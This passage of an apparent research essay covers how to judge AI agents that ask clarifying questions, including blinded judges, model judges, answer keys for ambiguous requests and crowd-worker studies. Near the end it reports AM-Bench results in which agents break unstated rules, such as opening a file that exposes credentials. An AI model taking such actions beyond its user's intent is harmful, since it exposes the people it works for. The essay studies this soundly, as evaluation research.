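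The four-group experiment would need more people than either study had. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the two groups differed in overall acceptance by 0.38 standard deviations. If the asking and the matching each contribute half of that, detecting either effect with the usual 80% probability would take roughly 870 participants, or about 217 per group.

### A second judge who never saw the questions

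A simpler remedy is to have somebody else mark the work. Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem, because a doctor who knows which patients received the new drug may see more improvement in them. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared trials whose assessors knew the treatment with trials whose assessors did not. It found no difference across objective and subjective outcomes together. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, knowing the treatment exaggerated the benefit. It multiplied the odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, by 0.64, so an effect that blind assessors would put at 0.50 appeared as 0.32. That estimate rests on a single underlying study. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also concludes that assessors who know the treatment probably overstate its benefits, with moderate certainty at best.

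By analogy, blinding the judge matters little when hidden tests score a software repair, but a good deal when a person decides whether a report or a website is satisfactory. Acceptance in *Is That Clear?* is also a subjective yes-or-no outcome.

The second judge should receive the request, a plain list of the requirements and preferences that now apply, and the finished work, but not the conversation. The experimenter should also remove phrases such as "as you preferred" from the work, because they reveal that somebody asked. Telling judges to ignore such clues is probably not enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study of code review by language models in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning the reviewer about it did not. Compiling the list is the hard part because the judge and the task giver may disagree about what the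 answers changed.

A second judge who applies the same standard to both conditions still needs to be able to tell correct answers from faulty ones. If the judge in the worked example accepted 61% of correct answers and 39% of faulty ones in both conditions, the real ten-point gain would appear as a gain of 2.2 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 8,100 answers in each condition, compared with about 380 for a judge who never made a mistake.

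An experimenter who cannot find good judges can measure how lenient the available ones are. This means mixing in some answers that are known to be correct and some with a planted fault, in both conditions, and then solving for the true share of correct work:

share correct = (share accepted − faulty accepted) / (correct accepted − faulty accepted)

For the question condition in the example, this gives (66.4 − 52) / (76 − 52) = 60%, which is correct. If the experimenter used the acceptance rates from the no-question condition instead, they would get (66.4 − 39) / (61 − 39), or about 125%, which is impossible. In less extreme cases, the wrong score would look plausible. The method also assumes that judges treat planted faults like natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted faults can make reviewers seem better at finding faults than they are.

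### Language models as second judges

A language model is the cheapest second judge, but its standard for accepting an answer can change too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against a list of criteria and a set of customer reviews. In each of the 19 tasks, the recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed one, and a review on the screen revealed any failure. The researchers varied the explanation of how the recommendation was made, from no explanation to a step-by-step description that included a claim that everything had been verified. They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described.

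The judges caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations on average in every version, although the researchers had expected that a confident account might make them less careful. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that the judges rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed ones. In the worst case, Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced the false rejections, though for the other three models they still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

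Detailed accounts therefore made some models stricter, while the questions in *Is That Clear?* made people more lenient. A model judge that reads the transcript of questions and answers could become stricter or more lenient, and nobody seems to have measured which. Chen and colleagues recommend removing or shortening the worker's account before the judge sees it, and tracking how often the judge rejects work known to be good. Both recommendations also apply to transcripts of clarifying questions.

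A model that judges work also needs checking against experts when the work is difficult. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts audited 60 pieces of multi-stage analytical work without knowing the benchmark's scores. Three language models that judged the same work agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another, so the benchmark reports the experts' estimates.

One option is to have a model and a person judge the work separately, then combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* finds that this is more accurate than showing people the AI's verdict and letting them decide. So the person should mark the work before seeing the model's mark.

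### Experts and long work

The participants in *Is That Clear?* were members of the public reading 200 words about a purchase they would never make. They received a small bonus for careful answers, whether or not they found the faults. An accountant who signs off a client's figures knows more, has more to lose and has much more to read than these participants did.

People who know more about a subject rely less on wrong AI advice, but they still rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed wrong AI labels on teaching decisions 66% of the time, compared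 with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ significantly. Neither study involved clarifying questions, but both suggest that being asked questions would reduce experts' checking less than other people's.

Length probably makes judging harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that browses the web. In one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result although a person was supervising. They then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. With only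 twelve people in each study these effects are uncertain, but less time, more confidence and no better detection resembles what happened after people were asked questions.

Even scientists find few of the errors in long work without help. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in research done by an AI agent and asked people to review it. Reviewers who could question a separate auditing agent reported findings that matched the planted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code. If experts working alone miss most errors, clarifying questions from the model cannot lower their detection rate much further. The questions could still make experts more likely to accept the work, because a reviewer who finds no errors must decide on other grounds, such as feeling understood.

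A professional who bears the consequences of mistakes still has a reason to check the model's answers, and a good question may even show her where the difficulties lie. If the model seldom errs, she may be right to check less, but she needs evidence of that, and two sensible questions from the model aren't enough. *Counting the Bandages* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a reviewer who can tolerate an error rate of q should check about 3/q pieces of that kind of work without finding an error before she skips review, or 300 pieces for a rate of 1%.

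Experts will probably also accept work more readily after answering questions, though the size of the effect is unknown. It could be stronger if an agent that works for hours asks eight questions instead of two, or weaker if the agent returns the result a day later, when reviewers remember the exchange less well. An experimenter could measure the effect by planting one breach of a stated instruction in professional deliverables like those in GDPval and having half the reviewers answer questions first. Review time would be informative even with a small sample, because it fell in *Is That Clear?* whether or not the answer contained a fault.

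## When the judge and the task giver disagree about what the task meant

A judge who never saw the conversation needs another account of what the task was, and there may be several. For example, a HiL-Bench task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Elfeki and colleagues recorded one correct answer for what counts as quick, but in ordinary work the task giver may never have written one down.

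Suppose the task giver is an analyst at a racing team whose database records how long each car spent in the pit lane. It lists 120 stops under 23 seconds, 205 under 24 seconds and 310 under 25 seconds. She had 23 seconds in mind when she wrote the request.

### Three scoring keys for one request

Three agents receive the request. The first guesses a limit of 23 seconds and returns 120 without mentioning a limit. The second asks what counts as quick. The analyst, who has since read a report that uses 25 seconds, tells the agent to use that, and it returns 310. The third picks 24 seconds, returns 205 and states its limit.

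A judge could score these counts against what the analyst originally meant, the task as her reply clarified it, or any defensible reading of the request.

| Agent | Limit used | Count | Original intent | Task as clarified | Any defensible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 23 seconds, not stated | 120 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Asks | 25 seconds, from the reply | 310 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
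| States an assumption | 24 seconds, stated | 205 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

All three agents counted correctly. Guessing scores higher than asking if the judge goes by the original intent, asking scores higher if the judge goes by the clarified task, and the two tie if the judge accepts any defensible reading.

The clarified key is also unfair to the other agents, because only one agent received the analyst's reply. Marking the others by 25 seconds penalises them for not knowing what she told that agent. Marking them by her original intent instead makes 120 and 310 both correct, but then the agents have done different tasks.

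The reversal also holds across many requests. Suppose each request has two readings, a model that always picks the usual reading matches the original intent 88% of the time, and the task givers' replies match their original intent 80% of the time, whichever reading they meant. Guessing scores 88% and asking scores 80% when judged by the original intent. When judged by the clarified task, asking scores 100% and guessing scores 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 73%.

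*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) shows how much scores on BIRD, the source of HiL-Bench's database questions, depend on the answer key. BIRD marks each answer against a single reference query. In 156 of its development questions, about one in ten, the wording leaves open a choice that changes the answer, such as whether to count rows or distinct entities. On 79 of these, where both readings are valid, four models scored 25% against the reference and 57% when either reading counted as correct.

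A clarifying question about the choice could add up to 32 points under BIRD's key but none under the more generous one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, when a model left out one reading, 72% to 94% of the time it could compute that reading if asked. If the same holds on BIRD, a perfect reply would add 23 to 30 points under BIRD's key.

Someone still has to decide which readings are defensible. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) treats two readings as a real ambiguity only if their queries return different results. By that test, cutoffs of 23 and 24 seconds for a "quick" pit stop would be the same reading if no stop fell between them, though data from the next race could make the results differ. The test also doesn't check whether a reading is reasonable. A 40-second cutoff gives a different count too, but few people would call a 40-second stop quick.

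Xu and colleagues checked their readings with software and two reviewing models. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 307 tests that passed and kept 232, rejecting about a quarter. A judge may also find the official answer indefensible. For a BIRD question about molecules with "double bonded oxygen", both reviewing models accepted only a reading that the reference query does not use. *SpotIt* (2025) has milder cases, such as a reference query that keeps only people whose position in a student club is "Member", though counting everyone in the club is just as reasonable.

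Model judges could replace the single reference. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026), they agreed with experts on 83% of the questions where the experts had a clear preference. But experts may have no clear preference when a question has two defensible readings, so this figure is weak evidence that models can apply the generous key.

### What an answer can do to a dispute

If the analyst replies "under 23 seconds" and the judge sees the reply, the dispute is over.

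The task giver might instead reply "under three seconds", meaning the time the car stands still while the crew changes its tyres. The database records time in the pit lane, so the agent finds no stops that short and returns zero. The limit is now clear, but she and the judge can disagree about what it measures, which nobody had considered before the agent asked.

When the task giver replies "25 seconds", she contradicts the answer key. The experimenter then has to decide whether she changed the task or made a mistake, and the transcript may not show which.

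A clarifying question can also change what the task giver wants. If the agent mentions that pit lanes differ in length, she may realise that a fixed time limit favours circuits with short ones, and ask instead for stops that were quick for their circuit. This is arguably the most useful thing a question can do, but the result would be wrong under the original answer key.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people's idea of a correct result change while an agent worked, and adjusted their marking to match. One task was to list all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site. Of ten attempts, one was fully correct, three gave reasonable but incomplete lists, one had an error that the participant noticed and thought acceptable, and five were wrong. The score is 10% if "all" is read strictly and 50% by the looser standard, although ten attempts are too few to estimate either rate well.

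The user's answer can also change parts of the task that nobody disputed. Some systems rewrite the request after the user picks a reading, and the new version may change a formula or drop a column. Xu and colleagues kept the original request and added the user's choice as one clause, which raised the share of readings that produced the right result by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

Real users often give unhelpful replies to clarifying questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 conversations with simulated users whose replies are precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, or who refuse to clarify. After each reply, the model must either answer or ask another question. Under the benchmark's scoring, it should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal and ask again after the others. The ten models tested tended to answer too early,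 and their decisions got worse as the conversations grew longer.

In the pit-stop case, a vague reply might be "the fast ones, you know", and a contradictory one "under 23, so anything up to 25". ClarifyMT-Bench would mark answering after either reply as a mistake. But it scores only the decision to ask or answer, so it can't show whether another question would have led to the right count. If the analyst refuses to clarify and says "just count them", the benchmark treats answering as correct, but a judge who marks by her original intent would still reject 205.

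### Crowd workers who could question the requester

Employers of online crowd workers dealt with unclear instructions long before language models could ask about them. In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) planted 65 ambiguities in 34 short web-search tasks, such as finding the release date of "the Harry Potter movie". They gave the tasks to 304 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

One group could not ask for clarification. The others could ask a question and propose an answer, or edit the instructions directly. Some had to wait up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct their suggestion, while others went ahead on their own guess.

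| Condition | Correct results |
|---|---|
| No clarification | 39.2% |
| Question, go ahead on own guess | 41.2% |
| Edit, go ahead on own guess | 40.2% |
| Question, wait for the requester | 62.7% |
| Edit, wait for the requester | 63.7% |

Questions and edits worked equally well when the requester responded, and neither helped when the requester didn't. Manam and Quinn suggest that wrong guesses cancelled out the benefit of right ones, because each guess became part of the instructions for later workers. Even when the requester responded, workers resolved only 24 or 25 of the 65 ambiguities.

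Waiting raised the median time per task from 136 to 173 seconds. Each worker received $0.40 per task, plus $0.10 for a suggestion that matched the requester's intent and $0.05 for one that didn't. If the reported average of 2.68 suggestions is the total from three workers on a task, suggestions added at most nine cents per result. On that assumption, a correct result cost about $0.77 when the requester replied and $1.02 without clarification.

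These sums leave out the requester's time, which Manam and Quinn did not report. Their system let the requester confirm a good guess with one click, but every worker's question still interrupted the requester. Manam and Quinn also planted the ambiguities, played the requester and marked the results themselves, so their replies were unlikely to contradict the key, whereas the analyst's did.

Some of the answers scored as errors would be correct under a more generous answer key. When a task asked for the price of an iPhone 6S, workers in the United States answered in dollars and workers in India answered in rupees. Both groups read the request sensibly, and one was wrong only because the requester had the other currency in mind.

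Clarifying the instructions once for everybody reduces interruptions. In *Prototype Tasks*, requesters first released a few sample tasks, read the workers' feedback and revised the instructions. In a field experiment, the revised tasks produced better work than the originals. An operator who sends an agent hundreds of similar requests could do the same, so that the analyst would define "quick" once instead of in every session.

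### Stating the assumption and carrying on

The workers who went ahead on their own guess were doing what an agent does when it states an assumption. Their results suggest that stating a guess does not make it better, so the benefit has to come from the task giver reading and correcting it.

Suppose the analyst takes a minute to answer a question, ten seconds to read a stated assumption, and a minute to correct a wrong one. If half the assumptions are wrong and she notices 70% of those, she spends an average of 10 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 60 = 31 seconds per request when the model states its assumption, about half as long as when it asks. But she also unknowingly accepts a wrong count in 15% of requests. Whether stating the assumption is better than asking depends mostly on how often she overlooks a wrong one.

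Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give some reason to worry about that. They tried three designs for summarising an agent's work, and people found the most errors with the one that focused on the task's specification, which they also liked best. But the final display, which lists the agent's assumptions, saved people time without making them meaningfully more accurate, and it raised the confidence of those who missed an error by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process was reasonable. A limit of 24 seconds also looks reasonable, so the analyst might read it and move on.

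Models also don't reliably state their assumptions. Xu and colleagues told four models to state any assumption the request didn't settle and to supply queries for other readings. The models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of the tests. In tests where they could compute both readings, they returned both 15% to 58% of the time.

Separating the decision about whether a request is ambiguous from the work of answering it helped. A system that did this, answering each reading in its own call, covered every reading for 29 to 63 percentage points more of the ambiguous requests than a system that gave one answer. In a simulated conversation, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked a clarifying question. The turn count leaves out the effort of reading two answers instead of one, so the saving in the user's time is probably smaller.

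Answering every reading at once works best when a request has only two or three. "Quick" could mean any time limit, but the agent could return the counts for 23, 24 and 25 seconds together. The analyst would then have her number whichever of those limits she meant, and a judge using any of the three keys could accept the answer, provided the key doesn't require a single figure.

### Actions that the request did not forbid

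A wrong count is easy to correct, but an agent may do something while counting that the task giver would have forbidden. Suppose it opens the team's confidential strategy notes, finds that the team calls a stop quick if it takes less than 23 seconds, and returns 120. The count is the one the task giver wanted, and she never said the notes were off limits.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested cases like this with 48 tasks. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs, and scored every run against the complete version of its task, including rules the agent never saw. Completion means that the agent produced the required result by the required steps, compliance means that it broke no rule, and success requires both.

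| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without the constraints, agents finished the work as often as they did with them, but every agent that finished had broken a rule. In one task, the agent had to find a meeting time. The complete request forbids opening a validation packet, whose description warns that it exposes credentials. The version without constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet has followed its instructions but still fails on compliance.

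By any defensible reading, that agent did nothing wrong. If all the violations were of this kind, success with missing constraints would be 77.5% instead of zero. Scoring against the original intent still makes sense for some purposes, because the credentials are exposed whatever the agent was told. The 4.7% is the rate at which agents stay within a rule the user forgot to state, not a rate of disobedience.

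Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. With missing constraints, success rose only to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of runs. The same calculation implies that they asked in about a third of runs when the goal was missing. An agent that doesn't know what to produce can easily see what to ask, but nothing in the request shows that a constraint is missing.

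Even the 3.2% estimate is optimistic because it assumes that any question recovers all the missing information. An agent that asked how long the meeting should last would be unlikely to learn that the validation packet was off limits.

### Measuring disputes

An experimenter could test whether clarifying questions reduce disputes by having pairs of judges mark the same finished work, with and without the transcript of the questions and answers. Before marking, each judge would write down what they took the task to be.

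Suppose pairs of judges mark 100 counts of quick pit stops, and each judge writes down the time limit they took "quick" to mean. Without the transcripts, they disagree on 30 counts, and in 20 of those they wrote different limits. With the transcripts, they disagree on 16 and wrote different limits in 5. Agreement rises from 70% to 84%, and comparing the written limits shows that the gain came from fewer disputes over meaning, which fell from 20 to 5. Other disagreements hardly changed, going from 10 to 11.

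Agreement alone can mislead, because two judges who accept everything always agree. A transcript that made both judges more lenient would raise agreement without settling what the task meant, so the experimenter should also report how much work the judges accepted with and without the transcripts. Chance also inflates agreement. When two annotators for ClarifyMT-Bench decided which examples to keep, they agreed 86% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.60, because they would have agreed on about 66% by chance.

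The other measure is the share of marks overturned on appeal. The task giver, or whoever runs the agent, could contest a mark, and a further judge would decide after seeing the request, the transcript and the reasons for the mark. If people contest 10 marks out of 100 and win 6, 60% of appeals succeed but only 6% of marks change, so experiments should report both figures. The appeal judge should also review a random sample of uncontested marks, because a task giver who hasn't noticed an error in the model's work won't contest a mark that also missed it.

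None of the experiments on clarifying questions described so far reports either measure. *ROSE* (2026), a method for marking database queries, comes closest to an appeal. After one judge passes a query, a second compares it with the reference and upholds or overturns the pass. The second judge also decides whether the two queries differ because the question was ambiguous, and whether the reference is correct. However, the procedure reviews passes, and the pit-stop agents would mostly be appealing failures.

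Xu and colleagues' results show how often an appeal could overturn a failing mark. On the 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, about 43% of the answers that BIRD's key marks wrong were right under the other reading. An appeal judge who accepted either reading would overturn all of these marks, while one who held to the original intent would overturn none. The experimenter therefore has to choose the appeal judge's key before marking starts, and use the same key for agents that may ask clarifying questions and agents that may not.
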